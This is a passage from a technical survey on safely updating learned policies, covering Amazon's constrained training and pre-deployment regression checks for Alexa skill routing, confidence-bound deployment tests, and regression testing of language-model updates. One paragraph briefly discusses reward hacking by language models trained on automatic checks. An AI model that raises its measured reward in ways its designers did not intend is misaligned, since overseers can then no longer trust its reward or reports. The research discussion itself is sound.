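where *p*(*k*) is domain *k*'s share of all requests, and λ sets the balance between reward and violations. Dividing by *p*(*k*) gives every domain equal influence. In the minimax method, a domain with 0.1% of requests supplies only 0.1% of the average batch, so its penalty weight grows very slowly at first.

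Kachuee and Lee set λ to 1, which removes the reward from the meta-objective, although the policy still trains on the reward. They tried values from 0.01 to 1 and found that λ had much less effect on the results than the two minimax settings did.

In their plot, the meta-gradient weight stayed near zero at first, rose rapidly and then fell. They suggest it fell because a higher reward became preferable once fewer violations were left. But with λ at 1, reward doesn't directly affect how the weights are adjusted. By their formulas, a weight falls when correcting violations in the first batch would make violations in the second batch worse. This may happen more often late in training, when the remaining violations have less in common.

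### The offline tests

The data consisted of about 40 million logged requests from 27 domains of very different sizes. Kachuee and Lee used 85% for training, 10% for validation and 5% for testing. They trained each policy four times with different random starting points and samples, and reported the average results. From each run, they kept the version of the policy with the lowest average violation rate across domains on the validation data.

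The table shows how much each of the three methods reduced the number of violations compared with a policy trained on IPS alone, which had an estimated reward of 89.45.

| Limits | Method | Estimated reward | Fewer violations, averaged over domains | Fewer violations, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Fixed weight | 88.95 | 63.67% | 63.67% |
| Global | Minimax | 88.91 | 63.28% | 63.28% |
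| Global | Meta-gradient | 88.94 | 75.91% | 75.91% |
| Critical | Fixed weight | 88.94 | 50.13% | 69.29% |
| Critical | Minimax | 88.93 | 37.88% | 62.51% |
| Critical | Meta-gradient | 88.94 | 60.63% | 79.69% |
| Explore | Fixed weight | 88.36 | 28.37% | 65.24% |
| Explore | Minimax | 88.11 | 61.51% | 81.50% |
| Explore | Meta-gradient | 88.41 | 78.23% | 89.95% |

The meta-gradient method removed the most violations in all three tests. The three methods earned almost the same reward under the global and critical limits, but the meta-gradient method earned the most under the explore limits. The fixed weight did worst there on the domain average, as might be expected when domains need very different penalties.

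Under the global limits, the two averages are identical to the last digit, which is unlikely for 27 domains of unequal size. The researchers may have averaged over the entries in each list of limits. The global list has only one entry, which covers every domain, so the two averages would then be equal.

The paper gives only the relative reduction in violations, 78.23%, which could mean a fall from 20% of requests to about 4.4%, or from 2% to about 0.4%. A request at 98.9% replication also counts the same as one that the policy reroutes completely.

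### What limiting change costs

Under the explore limits, the meta-gradient policy lowered estimated reward by 1.04 points, about 1.2% of the original value. That is roughly 0.13 points for each ten-percentage-point drop in violations. The loss is substantial, because Kachuee and colleagues regard even a 1% improvement as significant in a highly optimised system.

But only about half of the loss seems to come from limiting change. The critical limits led to a loss of 0.51 points. The explore limits differ from the critical ones only for knowledge and music, where they lower the minimum and add a maximum. A lower minimum gives the policy more freedom, so the additional loss of 0.53 points probably comes from the maximums, which require the policy to move away from choices that may already be the best.

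Those forced changes might help later by producing data for the next policy, but a test of a single update cannot measure that benefit. Amazon also normalised the published rewards, so one point does not necessarily represent one satisfied user in 100.

### The live comparison

An earlier workshop version, *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Contextual Bandit Exploration*, had no live test. Kachuee and Lee later compared the meta-gradient policy with the hybrid policy in a live test on Alexa users. Both policies had the same training data and network design, and a 99% replication target in every domain.

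| Policy | Change in reward against control | Replication of control |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | −0.01% (p > 0.05) | 98.13% |
| Meta-gradient | +0.19% (p < 0.05) | 99.11% |

The meta-gradient policy changed fewer than half as many decisions (0.89% against 1.87%) and still improved the reward. It also had 38.05% fewer violations than the hybrid policy. The hybrid policy missed its overall target, possibly because the copy of the old policy was imperfect.

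The two policies ran in separate one-week phases, each with about 3 million customers using the new policy and 3 million using the existing router. Having a control group in each phase removes the effect of anything that raised or lowered satisfaction for everyone, such as a holiday. But one week's mix of requests may have offered more room for improvement than the other's.

The paper also gives no significance test for the difference between the two new policies. If the p-value for the 0.19% gain was just below 0.05 and both estimates were equally precise, the p-value for the 0.20-point difference would be about 0.14. Comparing the two policies directly in the same week would have given stronger evidence.

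This test used the global limits, so it supports putting the limit into training but provides little evidence about setting different limits for different domains. It also covered only one update of each policy, not repeated retraining.

Amazon's researchers kept using domain limits. In experiments published in 2023, Ahuja and colleagues chose each version of their baseline policy by its average violation rate across domains. In the newer Alexa+, Amazon has been moving requests from Anthropic's Claude to its own models to cut costs, according to TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026).

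### Computing costs

Kachuee and Lee found that the constrained methods needed two to three times as much computation to train. A single run took between 4 and 24 hours on 32 graphics processors. The meta-gradient method offsets some of this extra computation because it needs little tuning. For each set of limits, they tried five settings for the fixed weight and nine for minimax, but used the same meta-gradient setting throughout. Reducing tuning matters most for an assistant that retrains often, since the best settings may change as developers add skills.

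### Rare requests

Experts must still decide how to divide requests into segments and what limits to set. Kachuee and Lee acknowledge that this takes manual work and that the division is arbitrary. A domain such as music contains many kinds of request, and the same limits apply to requests for a popular song and for an obscure radio station.

Breaking a rare request adds little to the average penalty. Suppose 1,000 of a domain's one million requests are for a particular radio station, and a new policy reroutes them all. With a 99% minimum, this adds about 0.001 to the domain's average violation, the same as if every request had a replication rate of 98.9%. Because one neural network handles all requests, an adjustment that slightly improves common requests may also break the rare one and still lower the total loss.

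Dividing by *p*(*k*) protects small domains but not small groups within large ones. Engineers could give the radio station its own limit only if they already knew it needed protection. Ahuja and colleagues make a similar criticism of methods that depend on broad, predefined segments.

### Change and harm

The limits apply equally to harmful and helpful changes. A replication rate of 99% on a request lets the probability of any action rise or fall by at most one percentage point. If the old policy takes a harmful action 0.1% of the time, the new one can take it 1.1% of the time, which is 11 times as often. If the old policy takes it 30% of the time, the new one must still take it at least 29% of the time.

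*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for language models that learn from automatic checks of their answers. The paper studies reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways the designers did not want. Penalizing a model for moving away from an earlier model limits how much reward hacking can increase. The penalty guarantees that reward hacking stays rare only if the earlier model rarely did it and the new model stays close to that model.

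A limit can apply to results instead of the size of a change. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) trains a policy on old logs while limiting the difference in average reward between groups of users. For Alexa, a similar limit could allow a large change that helps a neglected group and penalise a small one that hurts it. But it would rely on the satisfaction score, so it would miss harm that users do not notice or object to.

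## Deploying only when a confidence bound allows it

A new policy can perform worse than the current one even when limits like those Amazon tested on Alexa restrict how far it can move from the current one. An operator can instead replace the current policy only after concluding from the logs, with high confidence, that the new one performs at least as well. The offline checks at Microsoft and Amazon were less strict than this.

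### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, call a learning algorithm safe if it has at most a probability δ of returning a policy that performs below a chosen level. The operator picks both the level, such as the current policy's average reward, and δ, such as 5%. The method uses high-confidence off-policy evaluation, which calculates a lower bound on the new policy's average reward from old logs instead of a single estimate.

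A fifth of the data goes into finding one candidate policy, and the other four fifths into testing it. The test uses separate data because a search through many policies tends to pick one that did well by chance on the data used for the search. If two bad policies each have a 5% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%.

The strictest of the three bounds that Thomas and colleagues compared never failed in 100,000 trials on artificial data, although they had allowed it to fail 5% of the time. Being this strict requires more data. In a standard test problem, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the strict bound allowed an improved policy after 900 recorded attempts. Keeping the new policy closer to the original reduced this to 400, because the new policy was then less likely to look good in training and fail the test. A bootstrap, which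 estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, could allow improvements after as few as 50 attempts, but its 5% error rate is only approximate.

### The safe exploration algorithm

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, applied the idea to a system that learns continuously. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) repeats four steps for every request:

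1. The deployed policy chooses an action, and the system logs the situation, action, reward and propensity.
2. A second policy, which started as a copy of the deployed one, trains on this record with inverse propensity scoring (IPS).
3. SEA calculates a lower bound on the second policy's average reward and an upper bound on the deployed policy's.
4. If the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound, the second policy takes over and starts to collect data on its own choices.

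Each bound is the IPS estimate minus or plus a margin. In a simpler but equivalent form, the margin is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\,b\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of logged requests, *s* is the standard deviation of the weighted rewards, and *b* is the largest value that a weighted reward could take.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.05. The current policy collected the log, so its weights are all 1. Its rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3. The new policy's weighted rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and a maximum of 20, because the least likely logged action had a propensity of 0.05. The table shows how far the new policy's estimate must exceed the current policy's.

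| Logged requests | Margin for new policy | Margin for current policy | Lead required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.044 | 0.009 | 0.053 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0029 | 0.0008 | 0.0037 |

Rare actions make the test much harder to pass, for the same reason that they reduce the effective sample size. If the lowest propensity were 0.001, *b* would be 1,000. With 10,000 requests, the second term alone would add 0.86 to the margin, and hardly any policy could pass. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a wide interval means the data cannot support a confident claim about a policy, so failing the test does not show that the policy is bad.

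### Repeated tests and reused data

Jagerman and colleagues prove that, at any given moment, SEA has at most a 2δ chance of deploying a worse policy, where δ is the maximum chance that each of the two bounds is wrong. In their experiments δ was 0.05, so the limit was 10%. But SEA runs the test after every request, so the chance that it deploys a worse policy at least once can exceed 10%.

The 2015 paper mistakenly gave 2δ as the limit on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over *k* rounds. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to *k*δ. By the same reasoning, the limit for ten of SEA's tests at 10% each is 100%, which is no guarantee. An operator who retrains weekly could divide a 10% allowance among the year's 52 tests, but each test would then need about twice as much data to keep the same margin.

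SEA also trains and tests the new policy on the same log, although the bound assumes that the policy does not depend on the test data. In *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, Bourigault and Bourigault (2026) did something similar, selecting a policy and testing it on the same data without a correction, and wrongly approved a policy about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Setting aside test data avoids the problem, but it needed 1.4 to 1.9 times as much logged data as a method that corrects for the selection and uses the whole log.

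Newer methods better suit assistants that keep retraining. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all times simultaneously, and allows the logging policy to change based on earlier data. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) extends a guarantee for a single batch of logs to a policy that retrains on all its past data whenever a new batch arrives.

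### The simulated tests

Jagerman and colleagues tested SEA on text classification and web search with simulated users. To leave room for improvement, they trained the starting policy on only 1% of the labelled data for classification and 0.1% for search. In the noisiest search setting, users clicked on 40% of the irrelevant documents they looked at and 60% of the highly relevant ones.

The table gives the average gain in score per search over the starting ranker, across 10 million searches. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the list. The online learner updates after users' clicks and has no safety test.

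| Dataset and clicks | SEA | SEA without the margins | Online learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSLR-WEB10K, perfect | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.118 |
| MSLR-WEB10K, moderately noisy | 0.063 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| MSLR-WEB10K, nearly random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.085 |
| Istella-s, nearly random | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.014 |

SEA never deployed a worse policy in the experiments. When clicks were nearly random, it kept the starting ranker, which avoided a loss on one dataset but missed a large gain on the other.

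The version of SEA without margins deploys a policy as soon as its estimate is at least as high as the current policy's. It was just as safe in these tests and often learned faster. With moderately noisy clicks, SEA missed about a third of the possible gain because of the margins. The experiments therefore support testing a policy before deployment, but they don't show that the confidence bound prevented any harm.

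Letting the new policy collect its own data helped. On one classification task with noisy rewards, a policy that learned only from the starting policy's choices reached 53% accuracy, while SEA reached 70% and the version without margins reached 74%.

### Missing actions and capped weights

IPS cannot evaluate actions missing from the log, which are common in systems with many options, such as film recommenders. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that learning from such logs can "fail catastrophically". IPS in effect gives every missing action a reward of 0. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and a new policy sends 20% of requests to a new skill, the policy's expected estimate cannot exceed 0.8, so the policy will probably fail the test however good the skill is.

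Capping the weights also lowers the estimate. With a cap of 10, a success with a weight of 100 counts as only 10. The cap narrows the margin by making *b* smaller, but the estimate no longer matches the policy's true average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore describes the result as a safety certificate rather than an ordinary standard error. The operator must also choose the cap without using the test data. Thomas and colleagues set aside a twentieth of their data to choose it.

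An estimate that is too low is safe for the new policy's lower bound, but unsafe for the current policy's upper bound, because it makes the current policy easier to beat. With negative rewards, the estimate is too high instead. If a harmful action has a reward of −1 and never appears in the log, it counts as 0. If it appears with a weight of 100 and the cap is 10, it counts as −10 instead of −100. Either way, the new policy looks better than it is. Shifting all rewards so that the worst outcome has a reward of 0 avoids this.

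Some methods use a model to predict the rewards of untried actions. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them on a task with 10,000 possible labels, 2,000 of which the logging policy had never used. The new policy had to earn at least 95% of the current policy's reward. Without a confidence bound, both methods failed in all 30 runs of every setting, earning 56% to 84% of that reward. A policy trained to satisfy a lower confidence bound met the requirement in every run, but it chose new labels only 1% to 9% of the time.

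Kiyohara and colleagues then spread the learning over several deployments. A later policy may fall below the requirement if earlier ones exceeded it by enough to keep the average above it. With five deployments, the use of new labels rose to between 2% and 11%, but 2 of the 30 runs in one setting violated the requirement.

### Wrong rewards and changing conditions

A confidence bound on average reward does not account for errors in the reward itself. Amazon's scoring model estimated a larger improvement from Alexa's request rewriting than human annotators did. More logs would have narrowed the interval around the model's estimate but would not have brought that estimate closer to the annotators'.

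Search engines have a similar problem, because users click more on results near the top. In *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, Gupta (2025) trains a ranker to maximise a lower bound on its performance instead of testing a finished policy. In simulations on three datasets, the ranker matched the existing one after about 125 to 400 logged interactions, while ordinary IPS needed about 1,100 to 11,000. But the guarantee holds only if users click as the method's click model assumes. A later method in the same thesis drops this assumption and uses clipping to keep the new rankings close to the existing ones, much as Amazon limited changes in routing.

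Thomas and colleagues must also assume that the future resembles the logged past. They note that companies often retrain advertising policies every day because conditions change. Large logs make this problem easy to overlook. For 40 million requests and a reward standard deviation of 0.3, the margin is only about 0.00013. If a skill that handles 0.1% of requests stops working after the log ends, the average reward can fall by up to 0.001, nearly eight times the margin. The interval reflects only sampling error, so it would not have shown, for example, that Alexa's offline estimates differed from its live rewards.

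### A defect hidden in the average

A bound can also hold exactly as promised and still miss a serious regression. Suppose an update breaks 1 request in 100,000, and each failure costs a full unit of reward. The average falls by 0.00001. Over 40 million requests, about a week's traffic in Amazon's live test, the standard error is

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{40{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.000047$$

This is almost five times the fall, so the fall can't be distinguished from noise. The fall would equal two standard errors only with 3.6 billion requests.

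The update breaks 400 requests. If they are all for one radio station that used to play every time, anyone who filters the log for that station will find 400 failures out of 400. Ten failures in a row would have been enough to detect the problem, because even if the station normally failed one time in ten, that would happen by chance only once in ten billion times.

There is much less evidence before deployment. If the current policy sends these requests to the wrong skill 1% of the time, the old log contains only about four such failures. A skill that normally works 90% of the time has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing four times in a row. A search through 100,000 groups of four records each would find about ten such runs by chance, so somebody has to know which group to check.

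### Bounds on failures

Some recent methods bound quantities other than average satisfaction. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) uses old logs to calculate a range that should contain a chosen share of individual outcomes under a new policy. If the share is 95%, the worst 5% of outcomes can still be as bad as the reward scale allows.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator set a tolerated rate of violations, such as false claims in medical answers. The method then uses data from a policy known to be safe to calculate how much more likely the new policy may make any action. It derives this limit from the tolerated risk, whereas Amazon's engineers had to choose a replication target themselves. It still assumes stable conditions, and someone has to label the violations in the log.

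Bourigault and Bourigault certify that a given share of requests stays within a cost limit. They tested this on policies that choose among five language models, using logs in which the model was chosen at random. Certifying 95% of requests took about 1,900 records, and certifying 99% took 8,600. If the requirement kept growing at this rate, ruling out failures on more than 1 request in 100,000 would take roughly nine million records. It would also require a separate measure of severe failure, because a satisfaction score does not distinguish harm from ordinary annoyance.

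The number of records needed also depends on what the operator keeps from the log. Some summaries record the weighted successes of each action but enter every failure as zero, so they don't show which action failed. With such a summary, certifying 95% of requests took 26,700 records instead of 1,900. Storing two more totals for each candidate policy, the sum of its weights and the sum of their squares, removed the disadvantage without new data.

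### Whom the bound protects

SEA's bound mainly protects the operator, and users as a group, from an update that lowers the average measured reward. This is valuable when a company retrains often and nobody can inspect every change. But Jagerman and colleagues assume that the current policy is safe to run, so the bound doesn't protect against defects that policy already has. If the current policy gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a new policy that does so just as often can still be deployed.

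The bound also does not guarantee good results for any particular user or small group, because other people's gains can offset their losses. Under Kiyohara and colleagues' method, good results for early users can even offset worse results later. A test of their own request would serve the radio station's listeners better, and Amazon's engineers later added one to Alexa's checks before deployment.

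## Alexa's reported defects: hot-fixes and checks before deployment

An update can pass a test of average reward and still break every request for one radio station. By mid-2023 Amazon had added a check on individual requests to Alexa's skill routing. Ahuja and colleagues built this check from complaints. When someone reports that Alexa does the wrong thing, engineers first fix the problem by hand. They also keep the examples and test every later policy on them before it goes live. In the published experiments, there were only about 50 such examples, from 10 to 15 reported defects.

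### From complaint to hot-fix

Amazon kept the real incidents confidential, so this example is invented. After an update, when people say "play fan noise" at bedtime, Alexa switches on their ceiling fan. The new policy sends the request to home automation instead of a skill that plays sleep sounds. Average satisfaction barely changes, because few people ask for fan noise.

The report reaches the engineers with a handful of requests that reproduce the problem. They store these as regression samples, examples of an action that the policy must not repeat. The report usually also includes requests that show what Alexa should do, and the engineers store those as progression samples, examples of an action that is wanted. The records might look like this:

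| Request | Action | Type | Severity | Reported | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "play fan noise" | Home automation | Regression | High | 6 March | Active |
| "put on fan sounds" | Sleep sounds | Progression | High | 6 March | Active |
| "turn on the fan" | Home automation | Progression | High | 6 March | Active |

Without the last sample, a policy could pass by never choosing home automation for requests that mention a fan. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, describes the same risk with web search in its chatbot Claude. Testing only questions that need a search could produce a model that searches for almost everything, so the engineers added questions that Claude should answer from memory.

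Correcting the policy takes time, so the engineers first write a hot-fix, a rule that overrides it. Ahuja and colleagues call these rules "high-recall", meaning that they catch nearly all the problem requests, even if they also catch some others. In this example, the rule might apply when a request mentions a fan together with "noise" or "sound" and the policy gives home automation a probability above 0.6. Alexa then plays sleep sounds. The rule would also catch "turn off the fan, it's making a noise", and Alexa would play sleep sounds instead of turning off the fan.

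### Why hot-fixes decay

Alexa's hot-fixes for severe incidents depend partly on the policy's output, so retraining can stop them from working. Suppose a hot-fix for "play fan noise" applies only when the policy gives home automation a probability of at least 0.6. The old policy gave it 0.9, so the hot-fix always prevented the fan from coming on. The next policy gives home automation 0.55 and sleep sounds 0.45. This policy is better, but the hot-fix no longer applies, and the fan comes on 55% of the time.

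In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that a threshold set by hand may become invalid when the model behind it is updated. They also described an "improvement deadlock", in which a second model corrects the first and any improvement to either makes the whole system worse. The fan-noise rule has the same effect.

A hot-fix also removes requests from the policy's training. While the rule plays sleep sounds, the log contains no rewards for what the policy would have done with those requests. Retraining then has little data for correcting the policy, so the defect can return once the rule stops applying.

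Rules also accumulate, and ten rules that can each be active or inactive have 1,024 combinations, far more than anyone is likely to test. Sculley and colleagues warned about old conditional branches left in live software, citing the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

### Testing a policy on the stored samples

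Before deployment, the system runs the new policy on each stored sample and finds the policy's most likely action. A progression sample passes if that action matches the stored one. A regression sample fails only if the action matches the stored defective one, so it passes if the policy makes a different mistake. For example, if the policy sent "play fan noise" to shopping, the regression sample would pass, and only a progression sample with the same wording would catch the error.

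Each verdict has a certainty, *C*. For a failed regression sample or a passed progression sample, *C* is the policy's probability of the stored action. For the other two outcomes, it is 1 minus that probability. The paper's formula uses the most likely action instead of the stored one, which makes no sense for those two outcomes. Under that formula, if a policy gave a wrong action a probability of 0.95, a progression sample would fail with a certainty of only 5%.

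Eligibility, *Q*, is the probability that the policy will serve the request instead of a hot-fix:

$$Q(x) = \sum_a G(a,x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)$$

Here *G* is 1 if the hot-fixes would let the policy carry out action *a* in situation *x*, and 0 if one of them would block it. Suppose a simpler rule blocks home automation whenever the policy chooses it for a fan-noise request. If the policy gives a probability of 0.7 to home automation and 0.3 to sleep sounds, *Q* is 0.3.

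The system reports these results to the engineers. In a sample report from the paper, one progression sample fails with 99% certainty but has an eligibility of only 5%. Ahuja and colleagues consider this failure less worrying because hot-fixes would handle nearly all such requests.

### Combining certainty and eligibility

A user experiences the defect only if the policy makes the bad choice and no hot-fix steps in. *C* and *Q* give the probability of each event but not how often they happen together. The probability that at least one happens is *C* + *Q* minus the probability that both do. Since this cannot exceed 1,

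$$P(\text{both}) \ge C + Q - 1$$

The overlap also cannot be less than 0 or more than the smaller of *C* and *Q*. Three examples show how wide the range can be:

| Failure certainty | Eligibility | Least possible overlap | Overlap if independent | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

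Amazon's check blocks an update if the least possible overlap is above a threshold, which the company did not publish. If the threshold were 0.1, the check would pass the first example and block the second. The system skips the third because it runs the check only when *C* + *Q* is greater than 1.

The check also covers samples that passed, after converting their certainty of passing into a certainty of failing. For example, the report in the paper includes a regression sample that passed with 93% certainty, which converts to a 7% certainty of failing, and had an eligibility of 99%. Its least possible overlap is 0.07 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.06. A sample that passes with low certainty can therefore also block an update.

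Ahuja and colleagues chose the lenient bound to avoid blocking updates unnecessarily. Under the simpler fan-noise rule, for example, with home automation at 0.7, the failure certainty is 0.7 and the eligibility is 0.3, so the least possible overlap is 0. This is also the true overlap, because the rule stops every bad choice. A check based on the greatest possible overlap would use 0.3 and might block the update, even though no user would experience the defect.

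False alarms also add up over many samples. If each of 50 samples independently raised a false alarm in 1% of updates, together they would block about 40% of updates.

But the lenient bound can miss a serious defect. Suppose the policy gives home automation and sleep sounds a probability of 0.5 each. If the hot-fix overrides the policy when it chooses home automation, nobody's fan comes on. But an outdated rule from another complaint might instead override the policy when it chooses sleep sounds, and the fan would come on for half of these requests. In both cases *C* and *Q* are 0.5, so the system skips the check. With a threshold of 0.1, an update could pass even if 55% of requests like a stored sample went wrong.

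The bound may be unnecessary, because the eligibility formula already considers each action separately and the system could calculate the exact overlap whenever it knows how the hot-fixes treat each action. For a regression sample, the exact overlap is the policy's probability of the defective action if the hot-fixes let that action through, and 0 if they don't. It is 0 when the rule catches home automation and 0.5 when it catches sleep sounds.

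### When a policy fails the check

If a policy fails, operators change the hot-fix until the policy passes. In the first fan-noise example, the new policy gives home automation a probability of 0.55 and the rule no longer applies, so the overlap is 0.55. If the operators lowered the rule's threshold from 0.6 to 0.3, eligibility would fall to 0 and the update could go ahead.

Without the hot-fix, however, the policy would still switch on the fan, and the broader rule may override the policy on more requests. Ahuja and colleagues therefore treat hot-fixes as temporary and also train the policy on the stored samples.

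The paper does not report how many updates the check blocked or how many defects it kept from returning. Its experiments measured the training method, so there is no published evidence of how well the check works in practice. The check can also detect only problems that somebody has already reported. Engineers store the severity of each incident, but the published algorithm does not use it. Setting a lower threshold for more severe defects would be a simple improvement.

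### Hot-fixes in prompts

Companies that run language models can write hot-fixes as instructions in the prompt that accompanies every conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI traced this to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Training on the model's own output probably helped spread the pattern to other conversations.

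GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding assistant, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins. Like Alexa's hot-fixes, this left the learned behaviour in place. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

Prompt instructions can also become outdated. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these "grow stale" as the model improves. A comparison of two of Anthropic's prompts found signs of a regular cycle of adding and removing hot-fixes. According to *comparing system prompts across claude versions* (2025), Anthropic removed all of Claude 3.7's apparent hot-fixes from Claude 4's prompt, including one for counting letters. Claude 4 could count the Rs in "strawberry" without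 it, so the author inferred that training had replaced the instruction. The new prompt also added a hot-fix telling Claude not to begin replies with flattery.

A hot-fix can itself cause a regression. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy in Claude Code, its coding tool, by adding an instruction to the prompt. The model was to use at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final response. Several weeks of internal testing found no regressions. While investigating users' complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure their effect on a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction four days after release, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

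That instruction was one of three changes that led to a month of complaints about Claude Code. Anthropic struggled to tell the early complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. It said the fixes were possible because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. Alexa's regression samples come from the same kind of report.

### Finding what a language-model update breaks

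Updates to language models also improve some answers and worsen others. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, repeating each question ten times per model. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, but performance reliably improved on only 11.0% of questions and reliably declined on 10.3%.

Running each model once with randomness turned off missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it found were not reliable. Alexa's engineers have an easier job, because the routing policy directly gives the probability of each action. With a language model, they would usually have to estimate the probability of a bad answer by running the same request many times.

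*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, must pass every repeated trial of a test case for a safety rule, because even one prohibited action in five trials would be a breach in real use. But an agent that takes a prohibited action in 10% of trials would still have a 59% chance of passing all five.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, proposed testing groups of similar cases instead of judging each example separately, because language models give varying answers and are sensitive to the wording of a prompt. Results for such groups are less noisy than those for single examples and more specific than an overall average. *CASPER* (2026) takes up this proposal. Amazon's collection has about three to five samples per defect, but its check judges each sample separately. It could therefore approve a policy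 that handles "play fan noise" correctly but still switches on the fan for "play some fan noise".

One way to build such groups is to make small changes to known examples. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) used this method to compare successive versions of text classifiers. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%. A test then inserted extra spaces into 7,513 examples that both versions had classified correctly. The old version passed on 69% of them, and the new one on only 45%. Across all comparisons, the paper reports 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

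Engineers could protect users more easily if they could predict which requests an update will break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested measures such as the new model's confidence and its disagreement with the old model. The best measure varied with the task and the update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, which works like an automatic hot-fix. Their clearest success was on a set of 164 programming problems, where this repaired 5 of the 17 that the update had broken. The net gain was only three problems, because the old model failed on some that the new one had solved.

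Multi-step agents are harder to test because a second run may take a different path and never reach the original failure. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records a run and replays chosen parts of it while new code handles the rest. For all six failures studied, the resulting tests failed on the faulty code and passed once the code had a safeguard. The experiments used simulated model responses, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would catch a change in the model itself.

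Many ordinary software tests do not measure how well an agent does its job. The coding agent Qwen Code CLI had more than 300 automated tests, but none ran it on representative programming tasks. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), some releases that made the agent less effective or less efficient still passed the project's tests.

Anthropic recommends starting with a collection of 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, about the size of Amazon's. That advice is for agents early in development, when changes tend to have large effects. A mature assistant may need more, and 10 to 15 defects are very few for one with thousands of skills.

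### Retiring old samples

Ahuja and colleagues found it hard to decide when to retire a sample. For example, if the sleep-sounds skill closes, the policy can no longer choose it, so the progression sample for "put on fan sounds" always fails. Unless a hot-fix covers the request, the check then blocks every update until someone retires the sample or writes an unnecessary rule.

The regression sample for "play fan noise" would not cause this problem, because any choice except home automation passes. But the sample could become wrong if home automation started offering sleep sounds. The policy would then fail the check for choosing a skill that now gives users what they want.

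*Agentic Behavior Engineering* takes the opposite approach and never removes a case once engineers have fixed the failure. This makes sense for actions that should always be forbidden, such as telling a child to touch a live plug, but samples that depend on a particular skill need regular review. Amazon already relied on experts to decide which samples to add, which Ahuja and colleagues considered costly and not always reliable. Retiring samples takes more of this expert work.

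## Alexa's reported defects: retraining the policy on about 50 examples

Hot-fixes, which are hand-written rules, protect users from a defect but also keep the affected requests out of the policy's training, so ordinary retraining does little to correct the mistake. Ahuja and colleagues therefore trained Alexa's routing policy directly on the regression and progression samples that engineers had stored. Once the policy routes these requests correctly on its own, engineers can remove the hot-fix and let the policy handle them again.

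The main difficulty is that only about 33 stored samples were available for training, while the policy trains on about 67 million logged requests. Simply adding the samples to the log would have almost no effect.

### How the replay works

The solution is experience replay, which means showing the policy the same stored samples again and again throughout training. Before training starts, the program resets their rewards. Every regression sample gets the lowest possible reward, and every progression sample gets the highest. Each training step then works as follows:

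1. The program takes 32,000 logged requests, 1,000 on each of 32 graphics processors, and calculates the usual loss, *L*₀.
2. On each processor, it draws 5 stored samples at random and makes 20 copies of each, for a total of 3,200 copies.
3. It adds random noise to the policy's internal representation of each copy and calculates a separate loss, *L*ᴿᴾ.
4. It combines the two losses and adjusts the policy to reduce the result.

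The loss on the stored samples has the same form as the usual one, which uses inverse propensity scoring (IPS):

$$L_{RP} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\,r'\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\right], \qquad L = (1-\eta)\,L_0 + \eta\,L_{RP}$$

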